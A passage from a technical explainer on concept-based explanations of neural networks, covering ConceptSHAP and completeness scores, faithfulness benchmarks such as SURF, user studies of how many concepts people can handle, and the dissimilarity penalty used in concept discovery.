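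In the animal experiment, a concept whose nearest patches showed grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the prairie in which all three appear. A concept with an oval head and large dark eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. The class values showed which classes shared a concept. Methods that search for concepts one class at a time, such as ACE, do not show this directly.

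Later work has changed how the class value is computed. *Beyond Rewards* (2022), which applies ConceptSHAP to the behaviour of groups of agents, uses the plain accuracy on a class without subtracting chance. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) scores the concepts in each image and then averages over the images of the class, so its method can also explain a single prediction. ConceptSHAP cannot explain single predictions because η is an accuracy over many inputs. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, accordingly treats ConceptSHAP as a mainly global method.

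### Approximating the values by regression

The formula uses the completeness score of every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added concept. Four concepts have 16 subsets, ten have 1,024, and the 53 concepts of the animal experiment have about 9 × 10¹⁵. Each subset also has, by definition, its own best g.

Yeh and colleagues therefore use KernelSHAP, a regression method that Lundberg and Lee developed for input features. It predicts the score of a subset by adding up one number for each concept in it, and looks for the numbers with the smallest weighted squared error. In the standard form, the numbers for the full list must add up to its actual score, and a subset of k concepts has the weight

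(m − 1) / [ (number of subsets of size k) × k × (m − k) ].

Subsets with almost no concepts or almost all of them therefore get the most weight in the regression. The regression gives the exact Shapley values when fitted to all subsets and an approximation when fitted to a sample. Finding the concepts and calculating ConceptSHAP took about three hours for the animal photographs on a single graphics card of the time, and less than 20 minutes for the film reviews.

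Reporting the regression's errors alongside the values would show whether concepts overlap or depend on each other, which the values alone do not show. The regression assigns 0.4 to each of the two copies, but either copy alone scores 0.8, which is 0.4 more than predicted. It assigns 0.5 to each of the XOR partners, but either partner alone scores 0, which is 0.5 less than predicted.

### Four concepts in film reviews

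Yeh and colleagues tried ConceptSHAP on the film-review network described earlier, whose four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The reviews came from the IMDB collection, with 37,500 for training and 12,500 for testing. Each part of a review was ten consecutive words.

They also tested whether the concepts affect the network's output. For each concept, they appended five phrases, chosen at random from the 500 nearest to it, to the end of every test review. Before the phrases were added, the mean prediction was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

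| Concept | Frequent words in the nearest phrases | ConceptSHAP | Mean prediction after appending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: direct criticism | worst, awful, waste, poorly | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2: negation and low ratings | not, even, never, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3: mildly positive, often about plot | love, good, character, life | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4: strong praise | excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

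All four shifts go in the expected direction. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper asked for a control to check whether any unusual addition would move the output. Appending five random sentences moved the mean only to 0.498. This rules out added length as the main cause, but it is a weak test of the concept vectors, because phrases full of "awful" or "excellent" would probably move a sentiment classifier no matter how they were found. A stricter control would append equally emotional phrases selected without the vectors.

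The sizes of the shifts do not match the ConceptSHAP values. Concept 4 has the lowest value but the second-largest shift, and concept 1 has a lower value than concept 2 but shifts the mean by 0.413, compared with 0.152. The rank correlation between the values and the sizes of the shifts is zero, though four concepts are too few to conclude much. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 adds more to the completeness score because it detects weakly negative sentences that concept 1 misses. This is plausible, since a concept can have a strong effect on the output and still add little information beyond the other concepts. They did not publish the scores of the 16 subsets, which would show how much concepts 1 and 2 overlap.

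The four values also add up to 0.901, whereas efficiency requires 0.97. Rounding can explain at most 0.007 of the missing 0.069, and the paper does not comment on the gap. Google Research (2024) hosts code for an earlier version of the paper, but the instructions in *concept explanations* cover only the synthetic images and the animal photographs, so they do not explain the gap either. Values calculated exactly always add up to the score of the full list minus that of the empty list. The gap could therefore arise if a newly trained g scored below 0.97, if the empty list scored above 0, or if the regression did not enforce the total. The gap is larger than the differences between concepts 1 and 2 (0.026) and between concepts 3 and 4 (0.033), so the order within each pair is unreliable.

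### Other axioms and other totals

Feng and colleagues start from different axioms. They require a concept's importance to be a sum over examples, to stay the same when an example is split into two identical ones that share its probability, and to be high when the concept and the prediction agree. If the concept and the prediction are each coded as +1 or −1, the simplest measure that satisfies these axioms is the average of their product. In the zebra example, the two agree on 94% of the images, so "stripes" gets 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88, which equals its completeness score when chance is 0.5.

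Feng and colleagues' measure scores each concept separately, so copies do not lower each other's scores. Two identical concepts that each agree with the prediction on 90% of the inputs both get 0.8, instead of 0.4 under ConceptSHAP. But the two XOR concepts each get 0, because neither bit alone agrees with the output more often than chance. The values also no longer add up to the score of the whole list. The measure can show how closely one concept tracks the prediction, but it cannot divide the score for a result that depends on several concepts together.

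More recent criticism of Shapley values in explainable AI concerns the characteristic function, which assigns a value to each subset. In ConceptSHAP, this function is η. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the known flaws of SHAP, the standard Shapley method for input features, to the characteristic function in common use, not to the Shapley value itself. It proposes a different way of computing the values and claims that this overcomes all the limitations reported earlier. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the new characteristic function builds on a logical definition of explanation, in which a set of features explains a prediction if fixing their values guarantees that prediction.

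These results are about features, so they do not refute ConceptSHAP, but its values depend on the choice of η in the same way. For example, measuring agreement with the network instead of the true labels can change every value. If η is too high, ConceptSHAP divides an inflated total among the concepts. This is a real concern because *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) reports that earlier surrogates fail a basic check with random concepts. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) keeps only some of the concepts in a language model's input and, instead of accuracy, measures how similar the response is to a target text, such as the original response.

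Even with a better characteristic function, Shapley values alone would not distinguish copies from partners. If two interchangeable concepts together score 0.8, symmetry and efficiency give each 0.4, whether either concept would have been enough or both were necessary.

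## What a high completeness score does and does not show

A high completeness score shows that a trained map g can recover most of the network's accuracy from the concept scores. The score alone does not show that the concepts are meaningful, that the network relies on them, or that a reader who knows them understands the network, although people who publish such scores usually want to draw these conclusions.

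### Random directions keep much of the information

The function g can recover predictions even from meaningless concept vectors. If a layer has d numbers, d randomly drawn concept vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so their dot products with the activation determine it exactly. A linear g can then rebuild the activation, which makes the completeness score at least 1.

Fewer random vectors lose some information, but less than one might expect. Take two activations and let u be the difference between them. If w is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, (w · u)² is on average |u|² / d, because all directions are equally likely. Adding up these squares for m random vectors and multiplying by d / m therefore gives an estimate of |u|², the squared distance between the two activations. Its typical relative error is about √(2 / m):

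| Random vectors | Typical error in the squared distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 500 | 6% |

Concept scores computed with 100 random vectors roughly preserve the distances between images' activations, with an error that hardly depends on the size of the layer. In the late layers of a good classifier, images of the same class usually lie close together, so their concept scores also form a group, and a flexible g can learn which group belongs to which class.

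The table also suggests that a score of 0.9 with five concepts is better evidence for those concepts than the same score with 100, because five random vectors preserve distances poorly. The direct control is to train g again on an equal number of random vectors and report both scores. If ten chosen concepts score 0.90 and ten random vectors score 0.40, the choice of concepts made a large difference, whereas a random score of 0.88 would mean it made almost none.

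### A test with perfect and random explanations

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja tested several measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects in 101 classes, and cut the network just before the final linear layer. For each class i, this layer computes the output, before the conversion to probabilities, as the dot product of a weight vector f_i with the activation, plus a constant.

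In the "perfect" explanation, each class has one concept. The concept vector is f_i scaled to length 1, and the concept's importance is the original length of f_i. Multiplying the concept score by the importance gives the network's output exactly, except for the constant. Kumar and Ahuja made the second explanation by keeping the vectors but drawing the importances at random, and the third by drawing both at random. A sound measure of faithfulness should give the first explanation a perfect result and the third a poor one.

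They compared three kinds of surrogate. One is Yeh and colleagues' perceptron g, followed by the rest of the network. Another comes from ICE, the matrix factorisation method of Zhang and colleagues. ICE's measure also rebuilds the activation, but by adding up the concept vectors with their weights, so there is nothing to train. It then reports how often the predicted class stays the same and how far the output for the correct class moves relative to its size. The third surrogate is Kumar and Ahuja's own proposal, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), a weighted sum of concept scores. The table gives the share of images on which surrogate and network predict the same class, averaged over ten runs:

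| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Random vectors and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron g, trained with cross-entropy | 9.02% | 9.02% | 97.6% |
| Perceptron g, trained on absolute error | 6.13% | 6.13% | 6.1% |
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

In the first row, the surrogate almost always matched the network with random vectors and rarely did with perfect ones, which is the opposite of what should happen. Kumar and Ahuja do not explain this reversal, but the formulas in the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) help narrow down the cause. The surrogate computes each class's output from that class's single concept score, so the perceptron turns one number into a whole activation. The surrogate uses the same perceptron for every class.

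A very simple g would have been enough for the perfect explanation, such as g(s) = s × u, where u is a vector whose dot product with each f_i equals the length of f_i. Such a vector exists if the 101 weight vectors are linearly independent, which is easy to satisfy in a layer of 2,048 numbers. A perceptron with 500 hidden units can represent this g, so the 9.02% suggests failed training rather than missing information. The supplement gives a starting learning rate of 0.1, which is a hundred times the optimiser's common default and may have contributed.

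The random result is harder to explain, because g never receives all the random scores together. Images of a class may have similar scores on that class's random vector, in which case the perceptron could produce a high output for the class only when the score is close to its typical value. The other measurements fit this explanation. Although the surrogate found the top class with random vectors, its outputs had an average error of 168, compared with 1.97 for the perfect vectors, and a rank correlation of 0.02 with the network's outputs.

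ICE's measure works correctly for random vectors because, in 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given weight vector, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02. The rebuilt activation therefore produces an output close to zero, whatever the image. But the measure does not use the importances, so randomizing them does not change its score.

These results are a strong reason not to trust a single trained g. They are weaker evidence about the completeness formula, because the test differs from it in several ways. Yeh and colleagues give g all the concept scores at once, apply a threshold and a second scaling, and compare the result with the true labels. Training on absolute error also removed the reversal, but the surrogate then did equally poorly on perfect and random vectors. An analyst who computes a completeness score can check for the same failure by testing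 a set of vectors known to be sufficient, such as the final layer's weight vectors, alongside the random ones.

### A surrogate without a trained map

SURF replaces g and h with arithmetic that a reader could in principle do. If a class has K concepts with concept scores s₁ to s_K and importances α₁ to α_K, the surrogate's output for the class is

α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α_K s_K,

plus the constant of the final layer. Suppose that "stripes" and "grass" both score 2.0 and have importances of 1.5 and 0.5 for the class "zebra". The surrogate's output is then 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0. If the network's output is 5.0, the error is 1.0.

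Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be simple because it stands in for the mental steps a reader takes from an explanation to a prediction. If those steps require a perceptron with a million weights, a reader who sees the concepts still doesn't know how the prediction comes about. They also want the surrogate to use the whole explanation, including the importances, and the error to cover all classes, not just the correct or predicted one.

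SURF has two error measures. One is the average absolute error of the outputs over all classes and images. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's class probabilities and the surrogate's. If the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the result is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2, meaning that 20% of the probability is on the wrong classes. This error can be large even when the surrogate and the network agree on the top class. With perfect vectors and random importances, SURF's surrogate still predicted the network's class for 97.5% of the images, but 86% of the probability was on the wrong classes. The completeness score counts only top classes, so it would not reflect such an error either.

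Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class. Besides ICE, ConceptSHAP and a sparse autoencoder, these were CDISCO, which uses singular value decomposition, CRAFT, which applies non-negative matrix factorisation repeatedly, and MCD and HU-MCD, which represent a concept by several directions at once. On the Caltech-101 network they found:

| Method | Average error of the outputs | Misplaced probability | Same top class |
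|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Four of the methods reproduce the top class on about 99% of the images but misplace between a fifth and two thirds of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja attribute this partly to the fact that most methods find the concepts of a class using only images of that class. The vectors for "zebra" must also produce a low zebra output for a photograph of a ship, but these methods find them without using such photographs. Using more concepts did not reliably help either. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

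The ranking of the methods varies. On a VGG11 network, the sparse autoencoder again had the smallest errors, but it matched the network's top class on only 62.4% of the images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. When the task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph, which has a single numerical output, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO.

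ConceptSHAP's importances are Shapley values, which are shares of an accuracy. SURF uses them as weights in a sum that estimates the network's output, and there is no reason why that sum should be right. Kumar and Ahuja, by contrast, chose MCD's importances so that the weighted sum is correct for the part of the activation that the concepts cover. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* also describes a modified third-party version of ConceptSHAP, which first found 100 concept vectors for the whole network and then kept the five with the largest values for each class. ConceptSHAP's poor result of 6.3% therefore shows that a reader cannot calculate the network's output from the concept scores and Shapley values by simple arithmetic, but not that Yeh and colleagues' concepts lack information.

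SURF works only at the final linear layer, where a weighted sum can be exactly right. The rest of the network after an earlier layer is non-linear, so a linear surrogate there would make errors even with a perfect set of concepts. The completeness score is not restricted to the final layer. A perfect SURF result does not imply that the concepts are intelligible, because the final layer's weight vectors achieve one by construction. Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF together with a separate study of interpretability.

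### Many sets of vectors have the same score

Even with a well-trained g, the completeness score cannot identify individual concepts. This follows from a short derivation for plain dot products, without the threshold or the second scaling. Write the m concept vectors as the columns of a matrix V. The concept scores of an activation a are then

s = Vᵀa.

Now replace the concept vectors by mixtures of them, V′ = VM, where M is any invertible m × m matrix. The new scores are

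s′ = MᵀVᵀa = Mᵀs.

Because M is invertible, one can recover the old scores from the new ones. For every map g on the old scores, define a map on the new ones that first undoes the mixing:

g′(s′) = g((Mᵀ)⁻¹s′) = g(s).

For every input, the mixed vectors give the same rebuilt activation as the original ones, and therefore the same prediction. The mixed vectors can therefore reach at least the accuracy of the original ones. Undoing the mixture shows that the original vectors can also reach at least the accuracy of the mixed ones, so the two completeness scores are equal. For an input with several patches, the same argument applies to each patch.

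The completeness score depends only on the span of the concept vectors, which is the set of all their linear combinations. In the earlier example, "stripes" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grass" is (0, 0, 1). Their sum and difference, each scaled to length 1, are (0.42, 0.57, 0.71) and (0.42, 0.57, −0.71). The activation (2, 1, 2) scores 2.0 on both original vectors, and 2.83 and 0 on the mixtures. Adding the two mixed scores and dividing by √2 recovers the stripes score, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 recovers the grass score. The mixtures are therefore just as complete as the originals, although one stands for "stripes and grass" and the other for "stripes rather than grass".

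Restricting g to a perceptron does not remove this freedom. A perceptron's first step is linear and can absorb the inverse of M, so the best perceptron for the new scores is as good as the best one for the old scores, and any difference in practice comes from training.

The threshold in the published definition breaks the equality, but it doesn't necessarily favour the meaningful vectors. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, the threshold removed the small grass score of the activation (4, 8, 1). After scaling to length 1, the same activation scores 0.77 and 0.61 on the two mixtures. Both scores are above the threshold, so g can still recover the amount of grass. In this case the mixtures retain more information than the concepts with clear names.

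Replacing two concepts with their sum and difference can change how ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score, although the total stays the same. Suppose the network's output depends only on the stripes score, and the grass score is independent of it and symmetric around zero. ConceptSHAP then gives "stripes" the whole completeness score and "grass" 0. The sum and difference of the two are interchangeable in predicting the output, so each gets half. An analyst who started from those mixtures would report two equally important concepts, even though only the stripes direction determines the output.

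Labels restrict the choice of concept vectors but do not determine it, even when the vectors predict the concepts accurately. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) computed TCAV vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same network from two labelled photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with an average area under the ROC curve of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

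### Information that the network does not use

Concept scores can also be enough to predict the output when the output does not depend on the concepts. Suppose a network separates zebras from other animals without error, using only their stripes. Half the images show zebras, and grass appears in 95% of the zebra images and 5% of the others. A surrogate given only the grass score will be right 95% of the time if it predicts "zebra" exactly when grass is present. The completeness score of "grass" is then (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90.

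The surrogate reaches this score because g can return a striped activation whenever the grass score is high. Editing the grass out of a zebra photograph would change the surrogate's prediction but not the network's. A concept that has no effect on the network's output can therefore get a high completeness score if it is correlated with one that does. Only an intervention, which changes the concept and holds everything else fixed, can show whether the concept has an effect.

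Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected such interventions for text in *CEBaB*. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the opinion on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and the rest stayed the same. The result was 15,089 texts. Five people then checked each text and rated it from one to five stars. If a network predicts the star rating, the difference between its outputs for two versions of a review measures the causal effect of the edited aspect on the network.

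Abraham and colleagues tested how closely several explanation methods could predict these effects. The table shows the methods' errors for BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to predict ratings from one to five stars. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
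| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Regression on the four aspects | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Another review with matching aspects | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The overall error is the distance between the predicted and actual changes in the five class probabilities. The second column is one minus the cosine between these changes, so a prediction unrelated to the actual change scores about 1. ConceptSHAP estimated the size of the effects better than random prediction but did worse on their direction and overall. Its overall error was larger than that of random prediction in 10 of the 12 combinations of four networks and three versions of the task. The last row is a simple baseline that looks up a real review with the desired opinions on all four aspects and compares the network's outputs.

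The comparison puts ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage in two ways. Abraham and colleagues had to adapt it to give a separate answer for each text, which the original does not do. It also receives no information on whether an edit turns praise into criticism or criticism into praise, which makes the direction of the effect hard to predict. The two best methods in the table do receive this information. But random prediction also lacks it and still had a smaller overall error than ConceptSHAP. The study is therefore evidence against reading ConceptSHAP values as causal effects. It is not direct evidence against the completeness score, which does not measure what happens after an edit.

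Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a related doubt, that labelled concepts may be harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Explaining "bathroom" through "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room. They measured how well a simple classifier could learn each concept and each class from a network's activations, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its five most important concepts scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet").

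A network that detects bathrooms more reliably than it detects any of the five objects probably doesn't infer the room from those objects alone. A good fit between concepts and classes may therefore reflect which objects occur in which rooms. The network could still use the objects, because several weak cues can add up to a strong one.

### Leakage through graded scores

Concept scores can also reveal the class through small differences in their values. Researchers who study concept bottleneck models call this problem leakage. Such a model first predicts a list of labelled concepts and then predicts the class from those predictions alone, so it replaces an opaque network instead of explaining one. Leakage occurs when the concept predictions carry information about the class beyond whether the concepts are present.

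Suppose that a model distinguishes tigers, zebras and horses, that all three are equally common, and that its only concept is "stripes". The score for "stripes" is around 0.95 for tigers, 0.80 for zebras and 0.05 for horses:

| What the second step receives | Best accuracy | Completeness score, if the network makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes: yes or no | 2/3 | (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5 |
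| The graded score | 1 | (1 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1 |

With a yes-or-no answer for "stripes", the best surrogate can distinguish horses from the other two animals, but not tigers from zebras. The graded score allows it to distinguish all three. An explanation based on that score would attribute the difference between tigers and zebras to "stripes", although both have stripes.

The completeness score is also subject to leakage, because dot products are graded. The second scaling prevents leakage only when there is a single concept, since the proportions between several concepts can still leak information. One remedy is to recompute the score with yes-or-no concept scores and report the difference. This difference is best read as an upper limit on leakage, because the degree of a concept can matter in its own right, as the number or width of stripes might.

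### Exact sums that people cannot recognise

Some methods guarantee completeness by construction. In multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), a method by Vielhaben and colleagues, a concept is a subspace, such as a plane, instead of a single direction. As Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, describe it, MCD sorts activations into clusters that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace and uses PCA to find the main directions of each cluster. One further subspace contains everything at right angles to all the concepts. Any activation then has a unique decomposition,

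a = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K + a_rest,

with one part for each of the K concepts and one for what they leave out. If only a linear layer follows, with weight vector f for some class, the output splits in the same way:

f · a = f · a₁ + f · a₂ + … + f · a_K + f · a_rest.

In the three-number example, "stripes" and "zebra hide" both lie in the plane of the first two entries. MCD could treat this plane as one concept and so would not need to separate two such similar vectors. If the activation is (2, 1, 2) and the weight vector for "zebra" is (1, 2, 0.5), the output is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The concept contributes 4 of this, and the third entry contributes 1.

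The sum is exact for any choice of subspaces, even random ones, because the last term makes up whatever is missing. The useful measure is therefore the size of that term. MCD bases its completeness score on how much of the weight vector lies outside the concepts, so the score needs no trained g and differs from that of Yeh and colleagues. Kumar and Ahuja set the last term to zero in their benchmark because nobody can show a reader what it means. With five concepts per class, MCD then misplaced 43% of the probability.

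Grobrügge and colleagues kept MCD's decomposition but changed how it finds concepts. Their version, HU-MCD (human-understandable MCD), first cuts images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on human-drawn outlines. It then passes each segment through the classifier in a way that largely excludes the masked part of the image, and clusters the activations. The original MCD uses the coarse grid of a convolutional layer, so it highlights blocks that may cut across objects.

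To compare the methods, 41 participants looked at images with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each participant answered 15 questions, five for each method, and could also say which concepts were recognisable and describe them in one or two words.

| Method | Correct answers | Recognisable concepts | Recognisable, with a description of their own |
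|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.24% | 67.12% | 61.03% |
| ACE | 42.93% | 45.66% | 37.83% |
| MCD | 31.22% | 50.34% | 38.43% |

MCD can account for every output exactly as a sum over its concepts, yet participants matched those concepts least accurately. They did better with ACE, which has no measure of completeness. Participants recognised about half of MCD's concepts individually but often described several of them the same way, and Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to how similar the concepts of a class looked. HU-MCD uses the same exact sum, so its lead over MCD must come from how it finds concepts.

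The absolute figures depend on the task. Participants in Ghorbani and colleagues' odd-one-out test made almost no errors with ACE's concepts, but they did not have to distinguish concepts of the same class. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, which raises the averages, and used only ten classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Their questions test whether people can recognise a concept, not whether they can then predict what the network will do. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues criticise existing measures for often assessing the concepts and neglecting how well an explanation communicates them. They propose automated simulatability, which judges an explanation by how well a simulator can use it to predict the network's outputs.

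Grobrügge and colleagues also report that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD, because masking its most important concepts lowers the network's accuracy faster. Kumar and Ahuja consider such deletion tests unreliable, because masking one concept may disturb others and the altered images are unusual. In their own comparison, HU-MCD was more faithful with few concepts, but MCD overtook it as the number grew.

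### How many concepts people can handle

Adding concepts can raise the completeness score and make the explanation harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied this with 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three groups saw a photograph and a list of named concepts, with 8, 16 or 32 concepts depending on the group, and marked which were present. The study page used these marks to calculate a score for each of four scene classes, and participants had to say which class the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

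| Explanation | Present concepts that participants found | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants missed more concepts as the list grew, and they needed more than twice as long for 32 concepts as for 8. Their accuracy in naming the network's prediction barely changed and was only slightly higher than with example images. This accuracy varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The conditions were favourable, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which a correct list of concepts would have led to the right answer.

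Ramaswamy and colleagues offered participants explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, along with how often each was correct. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64, and the researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. This limit is based on preferences among five options, not on a point at which performance collapses. Recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8. The participants had little knowledge of machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults in a network might accept longer lists.

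Yeh and colleagues' explanation of the animal classifier used 53 concepts, more than this limit. A reader interested in one class can look at the few concepts with the highest values for that class, but the completeness score is for all 53 together. Scoring the shorter list requires training a separate g on those concepts alone.

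## Penalties that push concept vectors apart during discovery

An algorithm can search for concept vectors with a high completeness score, instead of only scoring vectors that TCAV or clustering has produced. The score alone cannot determine which vectors to choose, because mixtures of the vectors in a complete set are just as complete. In *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, the preprint of their completeness paper, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) therefore add two terms that favour vectors people can interpret. They describe these terms as a generalisation of PCA's requirement that vectors be orthogonal. One is a dissimilarity penalty, and its form changed between the first version of the preprint and the published paper.

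### An objective with three terms

In the published version, the search looks for the concept vectors c₁, …, c_m and the reconstruction map g that maximise

log-probability of the correct label + λ₁ R₁ − λ₂ R₂,

with

R₁ = (1 / mK) × Σ_k Σ_{a ∈ T_k} a · c_k

R₂ = (1 / m(m − 1)) × Σ_{j ≠ k} c_j · c_k.

The first term is the smooth stand-in for the completeness score described earlier.

R₁ is the average dot product between a concept vector c_k and its K nearest patches. These patches, called T_k, are the ones whose activations have the largest dot products with c_k, so they change as c_k moves. Yeh and colleagues set K to half the average class size, or about 269 for 26,905 training photographs of 50 kinds of animal. If R₁ is large, each vector points toward a group of real patches that an analyst can show to a reader. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called this ostensive definition,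 which means explaining a word by pointing at examples.

R₁ alone would produce duplicate concept vectors, because the direction with the most tightly packed patches around it is the best choice for every vector. To discourage this, the objective subtracts the dissimilarity penalty R₂, which is the average dot product between different concept vectors.

Another reviewer asked how anyone could optimise this objective, since the best g depends on the vectors and would have to be found again each time they change. In practice, one can train both together. Kazhdan's (2022) open-source library *concept based xai*, which implements the method independently, updates the vectors and g in the same gradient step and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The vectors then adapt to the current g rather than the best possible one.

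The earlier three-number example shows how the two weights trade off. Take the patches (2, 1, 2), (4, 8, 1) and (5, 0, 0), scale them to length 1, and let K be 2. The first set of vectors is "stripes", "grass" and "zebra hide". The second replaces "zebra hide" with (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is orthogonal to the other two:

| Third vector | R₁ | R₂ | 0.1 R₁ − 0.1 R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra hide = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.685 | 0.32 | 0.037 |
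| (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.593 | 0 | 0.059 |

Both sets span the same space, so with plain dot products they are equally complete, and the choice between them depends on the other two terms. The orthogonal vector is further from its nearest patches, but its lower penalty outweighs this. With λ₁ at 0.1, "zebra hide" would score better only if λ₂ were below about 0.029.

Yeh and colleagues' rule is to make the weights large while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95. Completeness can be high even when the concept vectors are similar, so an analyst who follows this rule also has to check the dot products between the vectors.

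### What the signed average rewards

R₂ averages signed dot products, so a negative value for one pair can cancel a positive value for another. A short derivation, which is not part of Yeh and colleagues' own account, shows the consequences. Multiplying out the squared length of the sum of all the vectors gives

|c₁ + … + c_m|² = Σ_k |c_k|² + Σ_{j ≠ k} c_j · c_k = m + Σ_{j ≠ k} c_j · c_k,

because every vector has length 1. The sum over j ≠ k counts each pair twice, once in each order. Solving for it and dividing by the number of ordered pairs gives

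R₂ = (|c₁ + … + c_m|² − m) / (m(m − 1)).

The penalty therefore depends only on the length of the sum. That length cannot be negative, so R₂ has its lowest value, −1/(m − 1), whenever the vectors add up to zero, however they are arranged.

For four unit vectors, the minimum average dot product is −1/3, and the set c, c, −c, −c reaches it. Of its 12 ordered pairs, 4 have a dot product of 1 and 8 have a dot product of −1, so the average is (4 − 8) / 12 = −1/3. Four orthogonal vectors have an average of 0, so the penalty is lower for two pairs of exact duplicates than for four distinct directions.

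The same weakness affects how the vectors move during the search. The penalty pushes each vector away from the sum of all the vectors, with a strength proportional to the component of that sum perpendicular to the vector. If the sum is zero, the penalty does not push any vector, even if two of them nearly coincide.

The penalty on a set can also fall without the overlapping vectors moving apart. "Stripes", "grass" and "zebra hide" have an R₂ of 0.32, all of it due to the dot product of 0.96 between "stripes" and "zebra hide". Adding a fourth vector, (−0.71, −0.71, 0), which points away from "stripes" and "zebra hide", lowers R₂ to −0.17, although their dot product is still 0.96.

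How much this matters depends on the layer. Many image classifiers set negative activation values to zero, so two activations never have a negative dot product. If c has no negative entries either, no patch has a positive dot product with −c, and choosing −c would lower R₁. When all the concept vectors have only non-negative entries, their dot products cannot cancel, and R₂ is lowest when the vectors are orthogonal. The nearest-patch term favours non-negative vectors but does not require them. Language model layers usually produce both positive and negative values, so −c may well have near patches, and cancellation is a more serious risk.

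Kazhdan's code also uses the signed average. It divides by m² instead of m(m − 1), which changes the minimum for four vectors from −1/3 to −1/4 but doesn't change which sets of vectors reach it. During training, the code tracks the total loss, the nearest-patch term and the accuracy, but it doesn't track the penalty separately, so a user has to compute the overlap between the vectors to find out whether any coincide.

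### Squares, absolute values and exact right angles

Squaring the dot products or taking their absolute values before adding them up prevents the cancellation. The table compares the three penalties for sets of four vectors, with sums over all 12 ordered pairs.

| Four vectors | Average dot product (R₂) | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners | −0.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
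| a, a, b, b, with a and b orthogonal | 0.33 | 4 | 4 |
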